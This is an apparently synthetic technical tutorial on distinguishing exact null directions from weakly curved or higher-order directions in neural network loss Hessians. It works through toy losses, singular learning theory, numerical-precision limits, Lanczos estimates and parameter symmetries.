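# How to Tell Exact Singularities from Flat but Regular Directions in Trained Networks

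## What can lie behind a curvature of zero

A neural network computes a function that depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a dataset. For a given dataset, the loss depends only on the weights, so we can picture it as a landscape where each setting of the weights is a place and the loss is its height. A minimum is a place from which no small step leads lower. Training tends to stop near a minimum, and there are usually many directions around it in which a small step barely raises the loss. The loss does not change at all along some of these directions and rises slowly along others, but the standard measurement of steepness gives nearly the same value for both.

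That measurement is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum w* the slope is zero, so for a small displacement δ

L(w* + δ) = L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third and higher order.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative, and a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½ht². A direction with curvature exactly zero is a *null direction*. Trained networks typically have a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero, and *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) also reports clusters that are close to zero but positive.

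An eigenvalue of zero removes only the second-order term from the expansion of the loss, so a step along its eigenvector can still change the loss through the higher-order terms. For this reason, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), who move networks along such directions in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, repair the network after each move.

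### Three cases and a crossing

Losses of two weights, x and y, with their minimum at the origin are enough to show the possibilities.

The loss L = x² does not depend on the weight y, so its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the y-direction is *exactly flat*. More generally, a null direction is exactly flat if it is tangent to a curve or surface of weights along which the loss does not change.

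The loss L = x² + y⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. But the origin is now the only minimum, so moving away from it along y raises the loss. Here y is a *higher-order direction*, one in which the loss rises as a fourth or higher power of distance.

In L = x² + ηy², where η is a small positive number, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 2η, so the direction y is *weakly curved*. The minimum is an ordinary bowl that is long and narrow, and rescaling y makes it round. Rescaling cannot do this when the y term is y⁴, because the term stays quartic.

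A weakly curved direction and a higher-order one can look identical if the loss is measured at only one distance. With η = 0.01, a move of 0.1 in y raises the loss by 0.0001 under both ηy² and y⁴. At a distance of 0.01, the quadratic term gives 10⁻⁶ and the quartic term 10⁻⁸, while at a distance of 1 the quartic term is larger, at 1 compared with 0.01.

Another loss, L = x²y², combines exact flatness with a fourth-order rise. It is zero along the whole x-axis and the whole y-axis, two lines of minima that cross at the origin. On the diagonal x = y, at distance t from the origin, it equals t⁴/4. The Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix, so every direction there is a null direction, but the loss is exactly flat only along the two axes. At the point (c, 0), the curvature across the x-axis is 2c², so the valley widens as c shrinks to zero.

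### A network with two weights

All of these cases except the isolated quartic minimum occur in one very small network. It multiplies its input x (a number from the data now, no longer a weight) first by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that f(x) = abx. The target is sx for some fixed number s ≥ 0. If the inputs have mean zero and variance one, the average squared error is

L(a, b) = (ab − s)².

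Its second derivatives are 2b² with respect to a twice, 2a² with respect to b twice, and 4ab − 2s with respect to a and b. At a minimum, ab = s, so the Hessian has the rows (2b², 2s) and (2s, 2a²). Its determinant is 4a²b² − 4s² = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, 2(a² + b²). At the balanced minimum a = b = √s, the eigenvalue is 4s in the direction (1, 1), where both weights grow together, and 0 in the direction (1, −1), where one grows and the other shrinks.

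Set s = 1. At a = b = 1, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to an exactly flat direction, because doubling a and halving b leaves the product unchanged, and the minima form the curve ab = 1. Since this curve bends, the straight line a = 1 + u, b = 1 − u leaves it. Along that line the product is 1 − u² and the loss is u⁴, so someone who measured the loss only there could mistake the direction for a higher-order one. Changing b to 1/(1 + u) brings the loss back to zero. A direction therefore counts as higher-order only if the loss still rises after the other weights are adjusted to compensate.

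With s = 0.001, the eigenvalues at the balanced minimum are 0.004 and 0. The direction (1, −1) is still exactly flat, but (1, 1) is now weakly curved. Setting a = b = √s + u along (1, 1) gives a loss of 4su² + 4√s·u³ + u⁴, so the quadratic term dominates only while u is well below 2√s, about 0.06. The minima now lie on two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The lowest pass between them is at the origin, where the loss is s², or one millionth.

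At s = 0 the two branches meet. The loss becomes a²b², the crossing of the previous section, and both eigenvalues vanish at the origin. The diagonal directions are now higher-order, because the loss grows like the fourth power of distance along any path that leaves the origin in one of them, even if the path bends slightly. Elsewhere on the axes, as before, only one eigenvalue is zero, and its direction is exactly flat. At (1, 0), for example, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

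### Regular and singular models

Statisticians make a related distinction between whole models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model *regular* if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and *singular* otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. To apply this matrix to a network trained on squared error, one treats the network's output as the mean of a bell curve with fixed width.

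The two-weight network fails both conditions. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same function, and the Fisher matrix, with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), has determinant zero everywhere. At a minimum of the loss, this matrix is half the Hessian. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Fisher matrix is also degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights in feedforward networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative input).

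A model can be singular while a particular direction in it is regular, as (1, 1) is at s = 0.001. Murfet and colleagues describe a mild case, called minimally singular, in which suitable coordinates turn the loss near the minimum into a sum of squares of some of the coordinates, with no dependence on the rest. The two-weight network is minimally singular for every s > 0. In the coordinates u = ab − s and v = log(a/b), its loss near the balanced minimum is u², which does not depend on v. When s = 0, no coordinates give the loss such a form at the origin. The Hessian there is zero, so the sum of squares would have no terms and the loss would have to be constant, which it is not.

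The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* makes the same point with another loss whose Hessian is zero at the minimum. If the Hessian's rank gave the number of effective dimensions, that model would have none, as though its loss were zero everywhere.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded, replaces the count of curved directions with a count based on volume. Take a small ball around a minimum, at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the ball, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights inside it whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. As ε goes to zero,

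V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, here always the local version that Lau and colleagues define around one minimum. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. The whole number m is the *multiplicity*, and c is a constant. When λ is smaller, the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls. When m = 1, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ).

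For a loss that is a sum of terms in separate weights, one can find λ from how far each weight can move while its term stays below ε. The condition x² < ε allows a range proportional to ε^(1/2), so a quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to λ. The condition y⁴ < ε allows a range proportional to ε^(1/4), so a quartic direction contributes 1/4. An unused weight can range over the whole ball whatever ε is, so it contributes 0. The volume of the region where the loss is below ε is, up to a constant factor, the product of these ranges, so λ is the sum of the exponents. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, which has λ = ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, the same as the two-weight loss w₁² + w₂².

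Restricting x and y to values between −1 and 1 gives these areas for the four small losses:

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Area with loss below ε, for small ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2, 0 | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | about 3.5 ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1 |
| x² + ηy² | 2, 2η | πε/√η | 1 | 1 |
| x²y² | 0, 0 | 2√ε · log(1/ε) + 4√ε | 1/2 | 2 |

The small number η appears in the area but not in λ. A direction with any positive curvature, however small, contributes a full 1/2 to λ, which is why Hoogland and colleagues warn against treating λ as a measure of how broad a basin is. The two losses differ in how fast the area shrinks as ε falls, and the area at a single tolerance may not show this. With η = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the area is about 0.0035 for the quartic loss and 0.0031 for the weakly curved one. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the quartic loss has eleven times the area of the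 weakly curved one.

The value 3/4 can arise from a statistical model as well as from a made-up loss. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) finds λ = 3/4, with multiplicity 1, for a two-parameter model whose Hessian has rank 1 at the origin.

Adding exponents fails for x²y², where the weights multiply each other. The general method is to change coordinates until the loss is a single product of powers, and to track the factor by which the change stretches volume. If a coordinate u then appears as u^(2k) in the loss and as u^h in the stretching factor, it gives the number (h + 1)/2k. λ is the smallest of these numbers, and m is how many coordinates tie for it. The loss x²y² already has the right form, and both weights give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The tie produces the logarithm. The extra area comes from the four arms of the region |xy| < √ε, which run out along the axes and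 widen towards the centre. For x² + y⁴, the substitution x = uy² turns the loss into y⁴(u² + 1) and stretches area by y², which gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 again.

For losses in two weights, λ can also be found graphically. Each term x^α y^β of the loss gives a point (α, β), and these points, together with everything above and to the right of each, have a convex hull. If the diagonal α = β enters this hull at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For x² + y⁴, the points (2, 0) and (0, 4) give δ = 4/3 and λ = 3/4. For x²y², the single point (2, 2) gives δ = 2 and λ = 1/2. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) turns this rule into an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial in two weights.

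The rule holds only in well-chosen coordinates. In the two-weight network with s > 0, the loss is u² in the coordinates u = ab − s and v, so the true value is λ = 1/2. If we instead write a = √s + p and b = √s + q, the lowest-order part of the loss is s(p + q)², whose points (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) incorrectly give δ = 1 and λ = 1, the value for a regular minimum. The error comes from the squared factor p + q, and the algorithm checks for such repeated factors before it reads off δ.

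The learning coefficient λ of the two-weight network at its balanced minimum is therefore 1/2 for s = 1, s = 0.001 and s = 0. When s reaches zero, the rank of the Hessian drops from 1 to 0 and the multiplicity rises from 1 to 2. For s > 0, λ is half the rank. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) restricts this relation to losses that are locally sums of squares. Nobody can carry out the algebra for networks of realistic size, so researchers estimate λ by sampling weights around the minimum.

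### Why the difference matters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models, penalises a model with d parameters by adding (d/2) log n to its misfit on n data points. This penalty comes from an approximation to the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data, and the approximation is valid only for regular models. The general expression, which Lau and colleagues give for the neighbourhood of one minimum, replaces (d/2) log n with λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. With n = 10,000, the general penalty is 9.2 for x² + ηy², 6.9 for x² + y⁴, 4.6 for x² and 2.4 for x²y², up to a constant that does not grow with n, whereas the BIC penalty is 9.2 for all four because each has two parameters.

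BIC is derived from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the probability distribution over weights with a Gaussian whose widths come from the Hessian. The result includes the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, as *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) sets out. A weakly curved direction makes the determinant small, which is harmless given enough data, but a single null direction makes it zero and the formula meaningless. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) avoids this by cutting off the spectrum at a threshold selected by cross-validation. Another remedy is a strictly convex penalty on the weights, which guarantees a usable Gaussian in the linearised form of the method, according to the paper on the software library *laplax* (2025). Both remedies let the computation run, but they treat an exactly flat direction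 and a quartic one identically, since both have an eigenvalue of zero.

The distinction also matters for theories of generalisation, which try to explain why trained networks do well on new data. An old idea is that flat minima generalise better, and in a regular model the product of the curvatures measures how much low-loss volume a minimum has. Murfet and colleagues point out that when some directions are exactly flat, this measure depends on the chosen tolerance. In singular learning theory, averaging predictions over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability gives an expected error on new data of about λ/n. Choosing the single best-fitting setting of the weights generally gives a larger error in a singular model, though not in a regular one. In experiments by Murfet and colleagues on small networks with three inputs, Laplace approximations gave errors at least ten times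 those of the other approximations they tried.

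## Why computed eigenvalues cannot settle the question

The puzzle over near-zero eigenvalues began with *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016), which trained small ReLU networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Most eigenvalues were at or near zero, in a cluster called the bulk, and a few outliers were much larger. Changing the data moved the outliers, while adding hidden units only enlarged the bulk. A few eigenvalues were slightly negative, which cannot happen at a minimum.

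A year later, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, trained networks to sort points into 2 to 50 clusters. In their main experiment, the number of outlier eigenvalues equalled the number of clusters. Both papers concluded that the Hessian is singular. Some of the eigenvalues in the histogram bar at zero are exactly zero, as that conclusion requires, but others are only small.

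Later spectra included much smaller eigenvalues. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) resolved the eigenvalues of a language model with 168 million weights down to about a millionth of the largest. The spectrum often had a head about as long as the model's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, followed by a tail in which the i-th eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(−0.65). Such a tail has no gap between the small eigenvalues and the zeros.

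### Rounding and the choice of threshold

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. The relative spacing between neighbouring numbers is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. Even a good eigenvalue routine therefore returns the eigenvalues of a matrix that differs from the Hessian by roughly that fraction of the largest eigenvalue, h_max. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves further than the size of this difference. The error is tiny relative to the outliers, but it sets a floor of about 10⁻⁷ · h_max in single precision. An eigenvalue below the floor can come out as zero, a different positive number or a negative number.

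Two copies of the two-weight network, side by side, show the effect. The output is abx + cdz, with independent inputs x and z, and the target is sx + s′z, so the loss is (ab − s)² + (cd − s′)². With s = 25, s′ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and both pairs of weights balanced, the eigenvalues are 100, 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0 and 0. Real networks do not keep their curved directions in separate weights, so we rotate the coordinates until the two curved directions mix equally. Their block of the Hessian then has 50.000001 on its diagonal and 49.999999 off it. Single-precision numbers near 50 are about 0.000004 apart, so the computer stores both entries as 50. The stored matrix has eigenvalues 100 and exactly 0, which means that rounding has turned a weakly curved direction into a null one before any eigenvalue routine runs. In double precision the spacing near 50 is 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the small eigenvalue is not lost to rounding.

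Rounding can just as easily make an exactly singular Hessian look regular. With s = 1, the point a = 3, b = 1/3 is a minimum, and the Hessian there has rows (2/9, 2) and (2, 18) and one eigenvalue of exactly zero. Single precision cannot represent 2/9 exactly, so the stored matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹.

Switching from single to double precision lowers the rounding-error floor by a factor of about 500 million, which is usually worth the extra memory. It does not help with the harder problem of distinguishing exactly flat directions from those along which the loss changes only at higher order, because both would have zero eigenvalues even in exact arithmetic.

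Because the floor is relative to h_max, it also depends on how the weights are scaled. The minima (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same function, but h_max is 4 at the first and 20,000 at the second, so the single-precision floor rises from about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.002. An absolute threshold has a different weakness, because continued training alone can push more and more eigenvalues below it. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) shows that under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the whole Hessian tends to shrink as the training loss approaches zero.

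Reporting a *numerical rank*, the number of computed eigenvalues above a threshold, requires choosing that threshold. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) excludes eigenvalues within h_max/1000 of zero to keep the bulk and estimation noise out of its counts of flat and negative directions. For the pair of networks above, this would discard any curvature below 0.1. Sagun and colleagues tried three automatic rules for separating the outliers: the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, the largest ratio, and the elbow of the plotted curve. For one ReLU network trained on ten clusters, the rules gave 2, 14 and 15 outliers. With fifty clusters, they gave 50, 51 and 49.

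When a wide gap separates the near-zero eigenvalues from the rest, any threshold inside the gap gives the same count. Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities, have such a gap. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) derives formulas for the Hessian's rank in these networks. The formulas exactly matched the counts from full Hessians computed in double precision, on images shrunk to 64 inputs to make the computation feasible.

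When Singh and colleagues used tanh or ReLU units, many tiny but non-zero eigenvalues appeared beyond the rank predicted by the formula for linear networks. A threshold at machine precision counted them all, which inflated the measured rank. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, they kept only as many eigenvectors as the linear formula predicts and still reconstructed the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. They conclude that the tiny eigenvalues matter little in practice. That is right for compressing the Hessian, but each of these eigenvalues, if it is truly positive, corresponds to a regular direction and adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient.

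A power-law tail has no gap in which to place a threshold. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−0.65), lowering the threshold tenfold multiplies the numerical rank by about 35, as long as the power law holds.

### Estimates from a few hundred products

The full Hessian of a model with 168 million weights has about 3 × 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store in practice. But a program can multiply the Hessian by any vector using about as much compute as a few gradient computations. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector and applies the Hessian repeatedly. After m steps, it produces an m × m matrix whose eigenvalues, the *Ritz values*, approximate the Hessian's spectrum. Each Ritz value has a weight that estimates the fraction of the true eigenvalues it represents. Meterez and colleagues took 1,200 steps, an unusually large number, but each Ritz value still represents 140,000 eigenvalues on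 average.

Lanczos finds the extremes of the spectrum first and the region near zero last. As a rule of thumb, Meterez and colleagues give h_max/m² as the smallest eigenvalue that m steps can resolve, which in their case is h_max divided by 1.4 million. If the Hessian also has large negative eigenvalues, the effective number of steps roughly halves, because the method has to find both ends first. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used ten steps to estimate the spectrum of an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Ten steps were enough to reveal large negative eigenvalues, but by the same rule they cannot resolve anything smaller than a hundredth of h_max, which includes all the eigenvalues of interest here.

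Some published counts of zero eigenvalues include every eigenvalue that the Lanczos algorithm failed to separate from zero. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 million weights, Granziol argued that at least 96% of the eigenvalues should be zero, and tested this by treating the smallest Ritz value as zero and its weight as the fraction of zero eigenvalues. The result largely agreed with the prediction, but Granziol acknowledges in a footnote that it can change with the number of Lanczos steps and that the weight sometimes splits between two Ritz values close to zero. Singh and colleagues avoided iterative rank estimates because these work only for well-separated spectra.

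Smoothing can hide the difference between a small eigenvalue and a zero one. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) compares a Lanczos estimate with the exact spectrum of a network of 15,910 weights and finds a total discrepancy of only 0.0012. But both curves replace each eigenvalue with a bell curve about 0.003 wide, so an eigenvalue of 0.001 overlaps almost completely with an eigenvalue of zero, and the agreement would be nearly as good if one were substituted for the other.

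Rounding also affects Lanczos. The vectors it builds should stay perpendicular, and when rounding spoils this, the method returns spurious duplicates of eigenvalues it has already found. Meterez and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps at every precision they tried. They fixed this by storing all the vectors and correcting them repeatedly, which took about 750 gigabytes per model checkpoint. Storing the vectors in a 16-bit format lowered the accuracy. Granziol and Juarev found a different 16-bit format adequate for Pythia-160M, a small language model, but they were mainly comparing outliers, which need less precision than the tail.

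Some programs introduce a further error when they multiply the Hessian by a vector v. They evaluate the gradient at a distance ε on either side of the network along v, then divide the difference by 2ε. On the two-weight network with s = 0, the loss along the diagonal through the origin is t⁴/4 and its slope is t³, so this method returns a curvature of ε² instead of zero and makes a higher-order direction look weakly curved. A smaller ε reduces this error but amplifies rounding. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best step in single precision is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which leaves typical errors near 10⁻⁵. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the best step is about 0.1 and the errors are near 10⁻². On Pythia-160M, steps of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² both obscured even the outlier eigenvalues. Automatic differentiation, which Sagun and colleagues used, computes the product without a step.

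### Training that stops early

Everything so far has assumed that the network is at a minimum. Training usually ends when the loss stops falling noticeably, and in the 2016 experiments on clusters in the plane the gradient still had a length of about 10⁻⁴. How much this matters depends on the split of the Hessian known as the *Gauss–Newton decomposition*. For a squared error averaged over N examples, with outputs f and targets y,

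H = G + R, where G = (2/N) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ and R = (2/N) Σ (f − y) ∇²f.

Both sums run over all examples and all outputs. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which contains only first derivatives of the outputs and never has a negative eigenvalue. R multiplies each remaining error, or residual, by the second derivatives of the output.

In the two-weight network, R shifts the curvature along (1, −1) at a balanced point to 2(s − ab). Suppose s = 1 and training stops at ab = 0.99. The loss is only 0.0001, but the exactly flat direction has a curvature of 0.02. If training stopped at ab = 1.01 instead, the curvature would be −0.02, which is one way the small negative eigenvalues in the early experiments can arise. The false curvature is proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so a loss that looks converged is only weak evidence that the false curvature is negligible. With a gradient of length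 10⁻⁴, the shift in this network is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, far above rounding error in double precision.

Only R can produce negative eigenvalues, so their size roughly indicates how much R distorts the spectrum. If the most negative eigenvalue is −10⁻⁴, a positive eigenvalue of 10⁻⁴ is not very reliable. More training helps, but often slowly. According to *Depth, Not Data* (2026), a group of eigenvalues in deep linear networks decays exponentially with training time and reaches zero only in the limit.

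A small gradient does not even guarantee that a critical point (a place where the gradient is zero) is nearby. On the diagonal a = b of the two-weight network, the curvature along (1, 1) is 6a² − 2s, which is zero at a = √(s/3). The gradient there is not zero, and it points along (1, 1), the Hessian's null direction. With s = 0.001, the gradient's length is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, below the level at which the 2016 experiments stopped. Someone who mistook this point for a minimum would conclude that (1, 1) is null and (1, −1) is curved, when the reverse is true at the real minimum.

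In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2020) call such places *gradient-flat*. They ran 100 searches for critical points, using a variant of Newton's method, on a small network trained to reproduce shrunken MNIST images. Of these runs, 14% ended at a likely critical point and 28% in a gradient-flat region. In 99 of the runs, the search passed at least one point where half or more of the gradient lay in the approximate null space. Ordinary training follows other paths, so these percentages do not apply to it, but the regions are features of the loss, not of the search method. One of the checks they suggest takes little compute, because it multiplies the Hessian by the gradient only once to measure the loss's curvature in the direction of the gradient.

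A more thorough remedy is to drop R and study G alone. In the two-weight network, G is twice the Fisher information matrix, which is degenerate everywhere, so the flat direction is null under G wherever training stops. G also classifies both directions correctly at the gradient-flat point. Sagun and colleagues argue that R is small near the end of training if the residuals are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs, and Singh and colleagues point out that R vanishes when the residuals do. When the residuals do not vanish, G can be misleading. At the origin with s > 0, G is the zero matrix, so every direction appears null, but the Hessian has eigenvalues 2s and −2s, and the point is a saddle.

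Bushnaq and colleagues change the loss instead. Their *behavioural loss* is the average squared difference between the outputs of a network with altered weights and the outputs of the original network on the same data. The original network has zero behavioural loss, so it is at an exact minimum however early its training ended. All residuals are zero there, so the Hessian of the behavioural loss is exactly G. For a two-weight network that stopped with weights a₀ and b₀, the behavioural loss is (ab − a₀b₀)², which is the earlier loss with s = a₀b₀.

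This gives later tests an actual minimum, where a rise in the loss comes from the higher-order terms. But it also changes the question, because two networks can make different mistakes and have the same training loss, and a path between them that is flat for the training loss can be curved for the behavioural loss. The behavioural loss also describes the current network, not the minimum that training was approaching. If s = 0 and training stops at a = b = 0.01, the minimum ahead is the crossing at the origin, where both directions are null, but the behavioural loss is (ab − 0.0001)², which has a weakly curved direction and an exactly flat one.

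### Too little data

G is a sum over examples, and each example adds at most one independent direction per output. With N examples and K outputs, the rank of G is therefore at most NK, and a network with more than NK weights has null directions whatever its structure. A network of the 2016 design with 70 hidden units would have 55,660 weights. On 1,000 images with ten classes, the rank of G is at most 10,000, so at least 45,660 eigenvalues are zero. On all 60,000 MNIST training images, the limit would be 600,000, which is more than the number of weights, so it would not imply that any eigenvalues are zero.

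The side-by-side pair of networks has such a direction when the sample is a single example (x₁, z₁). The loss then depends only on abx₁ + cdz₁, so it is exactly flat along the direction in which ab rises and cd falls to compensate. A second example with different proportions of x and z gives this direction positive curvature and raises the rank of G from 1 to 2. Further examples leave the rank at 2, and the two remaining null directions come from symmetries. The behavioural loss has the same problem, because it is also computed on a sample.

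Scarce data also distort the nonzero eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues discuss an idealised case in which the gradients of the outputs are uncorrelated and every curvature in the population equals 1. When the number of weights is 81% of the number of examples, the sample eigenvalues spread between 0.01 and 3.61, so a regular direction can look a hundred times flatter than it is.

Repeating the computation with more data shows which eigenvalues depend on the sample size. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, even deep in the tail. On Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev used thirty times as much data and saw no meaningful change. Finite data therefore seem to be a minor problem for language models at the scales Lanczos can resolve, but a serious one for small benchmark networks trained on a thousand images.

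### Zeros that a proof guarantees

Algebra can establish that some eigenvalues are exactly zero without computing them. For the two-weight network, the formulas of Singh and colleagues for linear networks give a Hessian of rank 2 at a typical point and rank 1 at a minimum with s > 0, which matches the direct calculation. Singh and colleagues prove less for networks with nonlinear units. Take one hidden layer of M active ReLU units, r independent inputs, K outputs and no bias terms. Under mild conditions on the data, the rank of G is at most M(r + K − 1). The network has M(r + K) weights, so at least M eigenvalues of G are exactly zero, one for each hidden unit. The same holds for the Hessian at a minimum where the residuals vanish. In deeper networks they also observed at least one zero per hidden unit but did not prove it.

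The theorem accounts for only a small share of the near-zero eigenvalues. A network with 64 inputs, 30 hidden units and 10 outputs has 2,220 weights, and the theorem guarantees 30 zero eigenvalues. The linear formula gives a rank of 640 for G. If that estimates the numerical rank as well here as in their experiments, about 1,580 eigenvalues are close to zero, and for about 1,550 of them neither the spectrum nor the theorem shows whether the curvature is zero or just very small.

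## Null directions that symmetries guarantee

One can prove from the architecture alone that some directions are null, without computing eigenvalues. In the two-weight network, for example, multiplying a and dividing b by the same factor preserves the output, so at any minimum of the loss, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the direction of that change. Such symmetries explain some of the near-zero eigenvalues in a spectrum, and the directions they explain are exactly flat, not just null.

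### From a symmetry to the Hessian

Write θ for all the weights together. A continuous symmetry of the loss is a family of changes φ(α, θ) that varies smoothly with a number α, does nothing at α = 0, and never alters the loss:

L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) for every α and every θ.

As α grows from zero, the weights start to move in the direction φ′, the derivative of φ with respect to α at α = 0. This direction is the *symmetry generator*. Differentiating the equation with respect to α gives

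φ′ · ∇L = 0,

so the gradient is always perpendicular to the generator. Since this holds at every θ, we can differentiate once more, now with respect to the weights. The result is the identity on which Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, build their account of the spectrum:

0 = Hφ′ + (∂φ′/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L.

At a critical point the gradient is zero, so the last term disappears and Hφ′ = 0. Any nonzero generator is therefore a null direction. It is also exactly flat, because it is tangent to the curve φ(α, θ), along which the loss is constant.

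In the two-weight network, the symmetry takes (a, b) to (e^α a, e^(−α) b), so the generator is (a, −b). At the minimum (1, 1), this is the direction (1, −1) found earlier. At (2, ½), it is (2, −½), which is tangent to the curve ab = 1. Multiplying the generator by the Hessian gives −2(ab − s)(b, −a), which is zero whenever ab = s.

Away from critical points, the loss can curve along a generator. Kühn and Rosenow illustrate this with the loss (x² + y² − 1)², which does not change under rotations about the origin. At the minimum (1, 0) the generator points along y, and the curvature in that direction is zero. At (1.1, 0) the generator still points along y, but the curvature is 0.84. The loss is constant on the circle through that point, but a straight step along y increases the radius, which raises the loss.

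The identity also limits how much false curvature early stopping can cause. For a rescaling like the one above, ∂φ′/∂θ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, −1 and 0, so Hφ′ is never longer than the gradient. The curvature along the generator therefore has magnitude at most |∇L|/|φ′|. Near a = b = 1, this limit equals the false curvature calculated in the previous section.

A symmetry that preserves the network's function, and not only its loss, gives the Gauss–Newton matrix G a null direction even away from critical points. Such a symmetry satisfies f(φ(α, θ), x) = f(θ, x) for every input x, and differentiating with respect to α gives ∇f · φ′ = 0 for every input and output. G is a sum of terms ∇f ∇fᵀ, so Gφ′ = 0 at any weights. In the two-weight network, ∇f = (bx, ax), which is perpendicular to (a, −b) for all a and b. The Hessian of the behavioural loss equals G at the original network,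 so it has the same null directions. If a program returns a Gφ′ well above rounding error, either the code or the supposed symmetry is wrong.

### Generators in common architectures

Most known symmetries come from a single layer or two neighbouring ones. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them, and a larger network inherits the symmetries of its parts. The table gives the generators of the main continuous symmetries, where A is any square matrix of the right size and all weights not shown stay fixed.

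| Component | Generator | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v | (w, −v) | 1 per unit |
| Linear layers W₂W₁ with hidden width M | (AW₁, −W₂A) | up to M² |
| Query and key matrices of an attention head of width d | (W_Q A, −W_K Aᵀ) | up to d² per head |
| Value and output matrices of the same head | (W_V A, −A W_O) | up to d² per head |
| Softmax after a final layer with h inputs | the same vector added to every row | h, or h + 1 with biases |
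| Unit followed by batch normalisation | w | 1 per unit |

The ReLU generator exists because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the unit has a bias, the rescaling multiplies the bias along with the incoming weights. These rescalings account for the one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit in the theorem of Singh and colleagues. A tanh unit has no such generator, since the only corresponding change that preserves its function is flipping the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights.

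Two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them have many more symmetries than two layers separated by a ReLU. Multiplying W₁ by the invertible matrix e^(αA) and W₂ by its inverse leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. The ReLU rescalings are the cases where A is diagonal.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a text, contain two pairs of linear layers. The query and key matrices affect the output only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the value and output matrices only through W_V W_O. A head of width 64 therefore has up to 2 × 64² = 8,192 such null directions, or about 1.2 million in a model with 144 of these heads. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. In these models, only the matrices A that commute with all the rotations give a symmetry, which usually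 reduces the query–key count from d² to d.

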